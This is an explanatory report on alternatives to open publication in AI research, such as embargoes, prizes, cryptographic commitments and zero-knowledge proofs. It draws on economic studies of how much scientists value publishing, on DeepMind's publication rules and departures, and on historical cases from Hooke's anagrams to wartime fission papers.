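# Alternatives to open publication in AI research and their effects on researchers and the spread of ideas

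## Why do AI researchers publish, and why is some work held back?

Open publication means making a finding available to anyone, with enough detail to build on. It has long been the usual practice in artificial intelligence (AI) research, which developed in universities, and AI researchers' careers still depend largely on published papers. But a published finding helps whoever reads it, including people who want to build more powerful AI systems. Some researchers and companies therefore withhold work, delay it, or show it only to chosen people, and others have proposed prizes or dated private records as rewards for work that stays unpublished. These alternatives differ in how much of a paper's value to the researcher they replace and how much they slow the spread of ideas.

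### What a publication consists of

AI researchers usually start by posting a preprint, a paper that goes online before formal review. They also submit the paper to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, where other researchers review it. The leading AI conferences have the prestige that journals have in most sciences. With the paper, researchers may release code, the data for training or testing a model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

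Researchers can withhold any of these parts and publish the rest. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, advises researchers to consider each part separately and release them to different degrees. A team might publish a small sample of its data, a reduced version of its model, or code that runs on one chip but not on hundreds. It can also choose how much detail to give about its central insight. Partial release was common well before anyone called it a safety measure. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that labs often left out the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication.

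Omitting code can make a paper's results harder to reproduce. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier exercise in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. The samples are tiny, though the difference is in the direction one would expect. For some findings, however, a competitor needs only the text of the paper.

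### What researchers and labs get from publishing

The main reward in science is priority, or recognition for making a discovery first, and it goes to whoever publishes first. A researcher who independently reaches the same result and publishes a few months later gets much less credit, however good the work. Credit leads to jobs and funding because hiring committees and grant-makers judge researchers by their publications. Since researchers can't claim credit for a finding without disclosing it, they have a strong reason to publish quickly.

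Rewarding researchers for publishing penalizes those who are cautious. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical researcher who worries about misuse, holds back a discovery and loses the credit for it, because there is no way to register an insight without publishing it in full. In another of its hypothetical scenarios, a talented newcomer chooses an employer that does not review risky research, since the freedom to publish everything is better for a career.

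Publishing helps companies recruit. Albergotti reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (2024) that for about a decade technology firms drew academics out of universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. It also gives companies credibility. The head of research at the software firm ServiceNow told Hemmadi (2024), in *Publish or profit*, that his group's work helps persuade customers and job candidates that the firm is serious about AI. Publishing brings influence too, since a company whose tools others adopt has some say in where the field goes next. Open projects can also improve a firm's own products. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, built a model covering 101 languages with thousands of outside researchers, then used what it had learned to improve its commercial models.

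But firms that publish can lose their lead over rivals. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to develop the models behind ChatGPT. Firms have since looked for ways to keep some of the benefit of publishing while giving away less to rivals. ServiceNow is less likely to publish on technology it is currently building into products, and when it does publish, it uses public datasets in place of its own. It sometimes files for intellectual property protection before publishing.

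Researchers and their employers therefore have different incentives to publish. Researchers keep the credit for a paper when they change jobs, while the company bears most of the competitive harm from publishing it.

### Capability-relevant ideas

A capability-relevant idea is a finding that would help someone build a more capable AI system, or build one more cheaply, whatever the purpose of the research. The Chinchilla results of 2022 are a good example because their value is fairly easy to measure.

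In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's AI lab DeepMind asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, between model size and training text. Model size, N, is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights). Developers measure the amount of training text, D, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must be trained on less text.

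The team trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. One of its three methods of analysis was to fit a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training text grows. If the exponents α and β are about equal, the best way to use more compute is to increase N and D in equal proportion. Earlier advice was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Under the new rule, both should grow about threefold, and the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

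Most large models of the day fell far short of that ratio. To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 60% for Gopher. It also needed less computing power to run because it was smaller.

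Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculated that the new rule cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four for models as large as the leading ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the factor at 3.7 for 2023. Their figure assumes that developers had been following the earlier rule, which is unclear for many models. They also found that the two rules perform almost equally well at small scale but that the gap widens as compute grows, so the labs with the most compute had the most to gain.

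A rival needed only one ratio from all this work, the number of training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team did not release the measurements behind its formula, so to check the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) had to recover 240 data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one gave about 20, in line with the DeepMind team's other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later confirmed that the ratio holds up under sizable errors in the inputs. Keeping the data private made the result harder to verify but did little to stop the idea from spreading.

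Some developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because they also consider the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio minimizes loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out that cost.

Safety research can also contain ideas useful for improving capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came in large part from researchers concerned with safety, and OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Research into a model's inner workings could suggest cheaper ways to train the next one. In early 2024 Albergotti reported that Anthropic was committed to publishing all its safety research while holding back capability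 findings. That policy is hard to apply to some papers because they contain both.

### Commercial advantage, misuse and acceleration

People withhold AI research for three reasons that are easy to confuse. The most familiar is commercial advantage, where a lab keeps a finding from competitors but remains free to use it. Labs can also keep safety research private for commercial or reputational gain, which is known as safety hoarding.

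A different concern is that fraudsters, propagandists, hackers or others will use a system or method to do harm. OpenAI gave this reason in 2019 when it delayed the full version of its language model GPT-2. A lab worried only about misuse could still show its work to a trustworthy rival. It would usually worry more about releasing a finished model or working code than an abstract insight, since most malicious actors lack the means to build a large system from scratch.

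The remaining reason to hold work back is that it may speed up AI development in general. The Chinchilla ratio, for example, let every large developer get more from the same chips, though it is of little use to a fraudster. Some people fear that AI systems will become very capable before anyone knows how to make them safe, and they want more time. On this view, sharing such a finding even with a responsible competitor is a problem, because the competitor will move faster. The lab that made the discovery will also move faster if it uses the finding in secret, so secrecy that fully protects a commercial lead only partly addresses the concern about acceleration.

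Whittlestone and Ovadya note that restricting research could leave control of AI with a few wealthy groups and nations, and that another team may well develop and release the same work anyway. Delaying publication can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time to build defenses.

Outsiders find it hard to tell why a company holds work back. Partnership on AI and Whittlestone and Ovadya both warned that a company can present a commercial decision as a responsible one. Critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 suspected that the company wanted publicity. Motives can also be genuinely mixed. Cohere told Hemmadi that it keeps back some data and performance improvements for both business and safety reasons. Commercial concerns now also affect what outsiders may say about AI systems. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant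 control over what external evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

### From open norms to closed labs

AI researchers were so committed to openness in the 2010s that many objected in 2018 to plans for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge readers for access. Companies took part in this culture, and the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). It has since fallen by 14%.

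The larger shift toward secrecy came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed how much money there was in selling models. Albergotti found that by early 2024 leading companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing altogether. Google, which had published the transformer, disclosed little about how its Gemini models worked. Google DeepMind later adopted an embargo for some of its research, requiring researchers to wait a fixed period before publishing a finished paper.

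Disclosure about the models themselves has also declined. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that major AI companies' average score on an annual transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop reflects new scoring criteria and the addition of four companies that all ranked in the bottom half, but companies also disclosed less. For example, Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the developers that no longer disclosed training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026).

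Published research has become more open. Coakley and colleagues used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among the empirical papers, the proportion that shared both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The study counted links to code without checking that they worked, so the true figure is probably lower. The proportion of papers with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them a competitive advantage. If so, the conferences can become more open while companies stop presenting their most commercially valuable ideas there.

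The release of model weights has followed a different pattern from the publication of research. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download, as have Google and OpenAI, which otherwise keep their main models closed. Releasing weights does not necessarily mean disclosing methods, and Stanford HAI judged DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta to be quite opaque about how they work.

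### The alternatives to open publication

Most of the alternatives change who sees a finding, how much of it they see, or when. Two of them, commitments and responsive release, depend on a dated record. In a commitment, a researcher publishes a string of characters that can later prove they held a document on that date, without revealing the document in the meantime. In responsive release, a researcher keeps a dated paper private until someone else publishes the same finding. Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy.

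| Arrangement | Who sees the finding | When | What the researcher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone | As soon as the paper is ready | Priority, and the jobs and funding that follow from it |
| Prize | The judges, and others if the rules require it | At judging | Money and public recognition |
| Private sharing | Chosen people who agree not to spread it | At once | Feedback, collaborators and a reputation within the group |
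| Commitment | Nobody until the author reveals the document | At a time the author chooses | Proof of the date, if employers and peers give it weight |
| Responsive release | Nobody at first, then anyone | After another team publishes the same finding | A documented claim to have found it earlier |
| Embargo | Colleagues at first, then anyone | After a fixed delay | Ordinary credit, unless another team publishes during the delay |
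| Staged release | Anyone, but only a part at each step | In steps, with time to watch for harm | Early credit for the announcement, with the rest to follow |
| Restricted release | Anyone sees the announcement; selected people see the details | Announcement at once, details on approval | Public credit, though few can check the work or build on it |
| Structured access | Users see what the model does, but not how it works | From launch | Visible use of the work, and revenue for the employer |

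## How much do researchers value being able to publish?

Economists measure the value of publishing by the required wage premium, the extra pay a researcher would need to accept a job that forbids it. Any substitute for open publication has to compensate researchers by that amount, in money or in some other form. The best evidence comes from the life sciences. There appears to be no comparable estimate for AI researchers, so their preferences have to be inferred from surveys, pay records and moves between employers.

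### Several job offers to the same biologist

Comparing the salaries of scientists who are allowed to publish with those of scientists who are not may fail to show how much they value publishing, because firms that allow publication tend to hire abler people, who would earn more anywhere. Their ability raises their pay while the freedom to publish lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical center and looking for a long-term job. The main sample was 66 people with 164 offers between them, according to Williams (2015), *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes from an MIT economics course.

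A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose a strong candidate has two offers of $100,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from a firm that doesn't. A weaker candidate has one offer of $50,000 with publishing and two of $60,000 without. Across all six offers, the publishing jobs pay more on average, about $83,000 against $80,000. Yet each candidate would earn a sixth less by taking a job that allows publishing.

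Stern's data showed the same reversal. When he pooled all the offers, science-oriented jobs paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared only offers made to the same person, science-oriented jobs paid less. This comparison removes the effects of ability, training and reputation, which are the same across all of a candidate's offers.

Stern's 1999 working paper put the salary discount for jobs that allow publishing at about 25%, but about a fifth is a safer figure. The abstract of the 2004 journal version gives no percentage. Williams reads that version's estimate of −0.19, on the logarithm of salary, as a discount of about 20%. The exact conversion is 17%, which means that a similar job without publishing would pay 21% more.

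This method controls for differences between people but not between jobs. Stern judged how science-oriented an employer was by whether it allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether new staff could continue their postdoctoral research. These features tend to go together, so part of the discount may reflect the freedom to choose one's own projects. The method also assumes that firms were equally serious about all their offers. Accepted and rejected offers looked alike, which gives this assumption some support. The result also held when Stern left out academic jobs.

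The discount could also understate how much these biologists valued science. In Stern's model, a firm that lets its scientists publish may become more productive, because they hear of useful discoveries earlier, and it may share some of the gain with them. Pay is then:

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S

Here γ is the scientist's ability, β₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to an ordinary firm, and S is 1 for a science-oriented firm and 0 for any other. βₛ is the productivity gain from science, φ is the scientist's share of that gain, and αₛ is the value the scientist places on a science-oriented job. For each unit of ability, the discount is αₛ − φβₛ. If scientists received any of the productivity gain, the value they placed on science-oriented jobs must have been greater than the discount.

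Stern also could not separate enjoyment from ambition as reasons for accepting lower pay. Williams points out that a young researcher might take a pay cut now because publishing papers could lead to a better job later.

### How widely the price varies

Stern's figure is an average for a small, elite group. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industry research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. In a made-up example, a scientist who would need at least $90,000 to take a job that allowed publishing and $105,000 to take one that didn't would have a required wage premium of $15,000.

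The answers varied a great deal. Some scientists wanted no extra money, and some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) found similar variation among more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would not give it up for virtually any amount of money.

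Because of this variation, a firm that attracts people who don't mind secrecy can keep its research secret for much less than the average premium. Scientists already sort themselves in this way to some extent. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for academic science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Sauermann and Roach argued in a 2011 working paper that a firm may even have to pay its scientists to publish.

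But the scientists who don't mind giving up publishing may not be the ones a firm most wants. Scientists who rated their own ability highly asked for a larger premium to give it up, as did those who had trained at top institutions. Sauermann and Roach attribute this to abler scientists caring more about publishing. Williams suggests they care more because science gives most of its rewards to the winners, so the people most likely to win have the most to gain from taking part. Abler scientists also expected higher pay at firms that let them publish, and restricting publishing made them more expensive still.

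These results fit well with Stern's. His biologists came from leading institutions, and the surveys would predict that such researchers put a high price on being able to publish. The surveys cover far more people, but respondents lose nothing by turning down a hypothetical job, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers.

If AI researchers vary as much as other scientists and engineers in how much they value publishing, a lab that stops publishing could keep most of its staff at little cost but still lose some of its best researchers. A lab that has always been secretive should have less trouble keeping its researchers, because the people who care most about publishing would have taken jobs elsewhere.

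### Why the motive matters

Scientists who care equally about publishing may want it for different reasons. Some see papers mainly as a way to get better jobs. In *The Price of Silence*, these scientists asked for a smaller premium to give up publishing than those who published to advance knowledge, other things being equal. This makes sense, since money is a fair replacement for something they wanted largely for future pay. They would still need a way to show their next employer what they had done, such as a dated private record or a reference from someone who had seen the work. Sauermann and Roach warn that if a firm does allow publishing, staff who accept lower pay while they build a reputation may later use it to demand a raise or to leave.

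Other scientists want recognition from their peers. Sauermann and Roach suggest that patents could increasingly earn them this recognition, as papers do, because researchers have begun to respect commercial achievements more. A prize appeals to the same motive. But patents are a poor choice for anyone worried about speeding up AI, because a patent has to describe the invention publicly.

For scientists who mainly want to advance knowledge, neither money nor a patent is much of a substitute for publishing, because they publish so that others can use their work. The closest substitutes are letting a smaller group use the finding or publishing it later. These scientists might agree to withhold a finding without compensation if they became convinced that publishing it would do harm, though the surveys did not test this. The researchers who most resist secrecy for commercial reasons could therefore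 also be the easiest to persuade when the reason is safety.

### What AI researchers thought they should share

A survey from September and October 2019 gives some idea of how AI researchers felt about openness before the commercial rush that followed ChatGPT. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Each respondent considered three of seven parts of a research project, such as the code or the training data, and said how openly researchers should share them.

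Of those asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84% said researchers must always share it. Only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents thought researchers should share code and training data, but not that they must. Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers.

These priorities make it harder to slow the spread of capability-relevant ideas, because a high-level description can be all that a competitor needs, as with the Chinchilla ratio. In 2019 a researcher could keep a model private without breaking a strong norm, and doing so gives some protection against misuse. Keeping the idea private would have been much harder to justify to colleagues.

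Yet 59% of respondents agreed that research institutions should practice pre-publication review, including 20% who agreed strongly. The question described such review as a serious discussion of the ethical implications of publishing. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. A researcher could favor such a review and still object when a manager blocks a paper to protect a product.

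Zhang and colleagues drew their sample from authors at two leading conferences, so people who had already stopped publishing were less likely to be included. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. The survey is now seven years old, and secrecy has since become routine at the leading companies. Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers should do in general, not what the respondents themselves would give up to publish.

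### Pay and papers in industry

Pay records show how much AI researchers earn when they move to jobs where people publish less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau data on their jobs and earnings. It compared researchers who left academia for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between academic jobs. Comparing only people who changed jobs makes sense because movers tend to get a raise wherever they go.

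Three years after moving to industry, the researchers were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower. They obtained 530% more patents, but from a low base, since their chance of patenting at all rose by only 6 percentage points. They also earned 63% more than similar people who had stayed in academia.

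Most of the 63% premium probably reflects demand for scarce skills rather than compensation for not publishing. The same comparison for scientists in general gives a premium of 23%. If compensation for not publishing explained both figures, AI researchers would have to value publishing nearly three times as much as other scientists, or give up much more of it. A shortage of people who can build AI systems is a simpler explanation.

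The timing also fits badly with the idea that companies paid researchers more to give up publishing, because pay rose sharply while many of them were still free to publish. Between 2001 and 2021, the gap between the top 1% of earners in industry and in academia grew from about $300,000 to $1.5 million a year, in 2015 dollars. Over roughly the same period, industry's share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32%. For much of that time, technology firms attracted academics by promising they could keep publishing.

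The jobs differ in other ways too. Someone who leaves a university may give up tenure and the freedom to choose projects, and may gain far more computing power. Researchers may write fewer papers in industry even if their employer allows publication, because product work leaves less time for research and produces fewer results that a conference would accept. The pay data leave out unexercised stock options, which makes industry pay look too low, and much of what academics earn from consulting, which makes academic pay look too low.

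Stern's method could separate publishing from some of these factors if someone collected the job offers that individual AI researchers received from labs with different publishing rules. Akcigit and colleagues cover moves between 2004 and 2018, before the leading labs became more secretive, so even a perfect breakdown of their 63% would not show how much researchers value being able to publish today.

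Rising pay may have changed how much extra researchers would ask for to give up publishing. If publishing is worth a fixed sum to a researcher, a lab that pays $2 million a year can make up for the loss of it with a small part of the salary. If the value of publishing grows with ability, as Stern's model assumes, the best-paid researchers would also ask for the largest premiums. The AI pay data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

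### DeepMind's publication rules and its departures

Google DeepMind is the best-known case of an AI lab restricting publication after recruiting people who expected to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo, long enough for another team to publish first. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing (extract in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

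DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, mentions papers with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. DeepMind also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer," and the rules were a direct reason some people left. DeepMind said it still shared a great deal of research.

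*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

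The two ratios are more than three years apart, with the report of the embargo between them, so they don't show whether the decline sped up once the rules changed. They also depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. Hires have to cover both growth and replacements, so the ratio of arrivals to departures is roughly:

ratio = 1 + g/x

where g is the yearly growth in staff and x is the share of staff who leave each year. Suppose that 10% of staff leave two labs each year. If one lab is growing by 150% a year, its ratio will be 16. If the other is growing by 27%, its ratio will be 3.7, even though its staff are no more likely to leave. These growth rates are close to Zeki's figures for Anthropic and DeepMind since 2022, which were 152% and 27%. DeepMind's falling ratio could therefore reflect slower hiring as well as more departures.

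People might also have left for many other reasons. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on a failure to prioritize AI coding abilities. Staff were also fighting the company over its defense contracts.

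Of the possible reasons researchers left, a change in the work itself is the hardest to separate from the embargo. After Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023, teams building Gemini products got more resources than research teams. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research lab and found themselves building products for Google. DeepMind reassigned most of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, and 13 of the 29 have left since the paper came out. People whose work changed in these ways might have left even if DeepMind had let them publish every paper.

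If the embargo was causing researchers to leave, losses should have been largest in the fields it covered, and there is some sign that they were. Over the 12 months to August 2026, specialists in language models and in systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of the people leaving DeepMind but only 15.6% of those joining. The lab did better in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rival companies were also offering the most money in language models, and Google's own difficulties were most visible there, so those explanations fit the pattern just as well. A better test would compare people whose papers DeepMind delayed with colleagues on the same projects whose papers it let through.

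Many researchers evidently don't mind working for a company that publishes little about how it improves its models. Anthropic was already holding back its capability findings by early 2024, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. It was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, hiring 25% of them over the 12 months, and they brought with them whatever they knew about DeepMind's methods.

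Anthropic's high ratio comes partly from its rapid growth and the valuable stock it had to offer. It also publishes safety research, so some of its staff can still build a public record. And people who joined Anthropic could know its policy beforehand, while many at DeepMind had taken their jobs under more open rules. Based on Sauermann and Roach's surveys, we would expect the two labs to differ, because a lab that is secretive from the start attracts people who need little extra pay to give up publishing, while a lab that tightens its rules later already employs some people who would need a lot.

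## How can researchers get credit for work that stays private?

In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published an anagram, ceiiinosssttuv. Two years later he gave the solution, "ut tensio, sic vis" (as the extension, so the force), which physicists now call Hooke's law of springs. Anyone could check that the letters matched, so Hooke could show that he had known the law in 1676, although nobody else had been able to use it in the meantime.

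Seventeenth-century scholars often encrypted a discovery when they needed more time to perfect it, according to BSHM's *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*. Some also asked an institution to vouch for the date. According to the Royal Society's *Discoveries in anagrams*, the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens sent 14 anagrams to the Society in London in 1669 to secure his priority, and the Society noted them at its meeting that October.

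But anagrams are weak evidence, because the same letters can often spell more than one sentence. When Galileo circulated an anagram about Saturn in 1610, the astronomer Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a line of Latin about two moons of Mars. A dishonest author could wait to see which solution turned out to be true. Copying errors can also spoil an anagram. Hooke hid his rule for the ideal shape of an arch in another anagram, which nobody solved until after his death. *Arches, anagrams and plagiarism* (2010) found three wrong letters in the version most people now quote.

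### How a commitment works

A commitment does the same job for a document of any length. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string.

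1. The author finishes the document, m, and picks a long random number, r.
2. The author computes c = H(m, r), the hash of the document and the random number together.
3. The author publishes c in a place whose dates other people trust, such as a newspaper or a public blockchain, and keeps exact copies of m and r.
4. To open the commitment, the author publishes m and r. Anyone can then compute H(m, r) and check that it equals c.

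If the strings match, the author had the document by the day c appeared. To cheat, the author would need two different documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take about 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer.

The random number is needed because some findings are easy to guess. Suppose DeepMind's researchers had committed to one sentence giving the Chinchilla ratio as 20 tokens per parameter. A rival who guessed the wording could have hashed the sentence with every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and found the match in under a second. If the hash also included a 256-bit random number r, the rival would have to guess r too, from 2^256 possible values. A whole paper is much harder to guess than a sentence, but without the random number, anyone with a leaked copy could still confirm that it was genuine.

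A commitment proves that the author had a document, but the document may be wrong or copied from someone else. A researcher who didn't know whether a new training method would work at large scale could also commit to one paper saying it would and another saying it wouldn't, then open whichever turned out to be right. With 1,024 commitments, a researcher could cover every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, then open the correct one and seem to have predicted all ten. A public register would help if researchers had to post every commitment under their own names, because readers could then see how many they had never opened.

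A commitment does very little for an author's career until the author opens it, because a hiring committee can't tell from the string whether the work is valuable. The author could show the committee the document in confidence, but only if their current employer, who probably owns the work, allows it. *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) points out that computer scientists usually establish priority by posting a preprint, which also carries a date. A preprint earns credit immediately because everyone can read it.

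### Proving a result without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In March 2026, Google used one to support an estimate of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. The best earlier estimate was almost 20 times higher.

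The Google team wanted to persuade people to replace the vulnerable cryptography in time. It feared that publishing the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, would help attackers, but an alarming estimate without evidence could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google also consulted the US government before publishing, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

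The secret circuits carry out point addition, the step of the attack that uses the most resources. To support its claims about them, the team wrote a public program that takes a circuit as private input and computes its SHA-256 hash, which commits the team to that circuit. The program uses the circuit's contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, so the team can't choose easy ones. It then runs the circuit on every input, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and the Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive operations. Other software produces a short proof that the program finished without finding an error, and readers can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

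If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^−130. The margin has to be that large because a cheat could keep altering a faulty circuit until it happened to generate inputs that it could pass. Readers can work out the cost of the whole attack from a formula in the paper:

total Toffoli gates = 28 × (G + 3 × 2^16)

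G is the number of Toffoli gates in one point addition. The team proved that G is at most 2.1 million for the faster of its two circuits. This gives a total of about 64 million, which is within the 70 million the team announced.

The proof gave the team public credit at once, which a bare commitment could not have. But readers had to trust the checking software instead of experts who had examined the circuit, and the software had bugs. About two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof of an even better circuit, and it passed Google's check. One bug let operations go uncounted, so a circuit with almost 6 million Toffoli gates appeared to have none. Another let the circuit erase data in a way that is impossible on a quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) says that Google has fixed the code and that its scientific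 claims still stand. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published the simulator and instructions for generating proofs.

The method stayed secret for two months. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) then presented circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explained why this happened so quickly. Gidney had found Google's improvement, and he and his colleagues had already published a compact way to multiply numbers in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of point addition, so Schrottenloher only had to read their earlier work and combine the ideas. Gidney added that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and that they can sometimes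 find a solution once they know one exists. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

The arrangement worked fairly well for assigning credit. Schrottenloher compared his circuits with those of Babbush and colleagues throughout, and Gidney congratulated him for being the first to match them. The Google team may still lose citations, because anyone who wants to build on a circuit can now use Schrottenloher's. Trail of Bits observed that papers written to help others replicate the work are usually the ones researchers later cite.

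AI researchers could do something similar for an algorithm whose operations a program can count, such as a faster way to multiply matrices. It would be much harder for many capability-relevant ideas. The evidence for the Chinchilla ratio came from over 400 training runs, and proving a computation in zero knowledge takes far more computing power than doing it. DeepMind also could not have stated its finding without revealing the ratio, because the ratio was the whole finding. A lab could prove something vaguer, such as that it had a model of a certain size with a certain test score, but then rivals would know there was something to look for.

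### Dated papers in wartime

Physicists used a simpler method during the Second World War. Journals recorded the date a paper arrived and printed it years later. An earlier attempt at secrecy had failed. In early 1939, soon after nuclear fission was discovered, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. He feared that Germany would use the results to build a bomb. Physicists in the United States agreed to delay their papers and British colleagues were willing to help, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. The Americans then let their papers appear, and the French team published its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. After that, physicists who continued to withhold the same findings would have lost credit for them without keeping them secret.

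In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the US National Research Council to set up a committee to review sensitive papers. Journal editors sent it submissions on fission, and authors agreed to wait if the committee advised against publication. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors who waited kept their claim to priority. Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues submitted a paper on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941, and *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the date it had arrived. In 1951 Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for their work on elements heavier than uranium.

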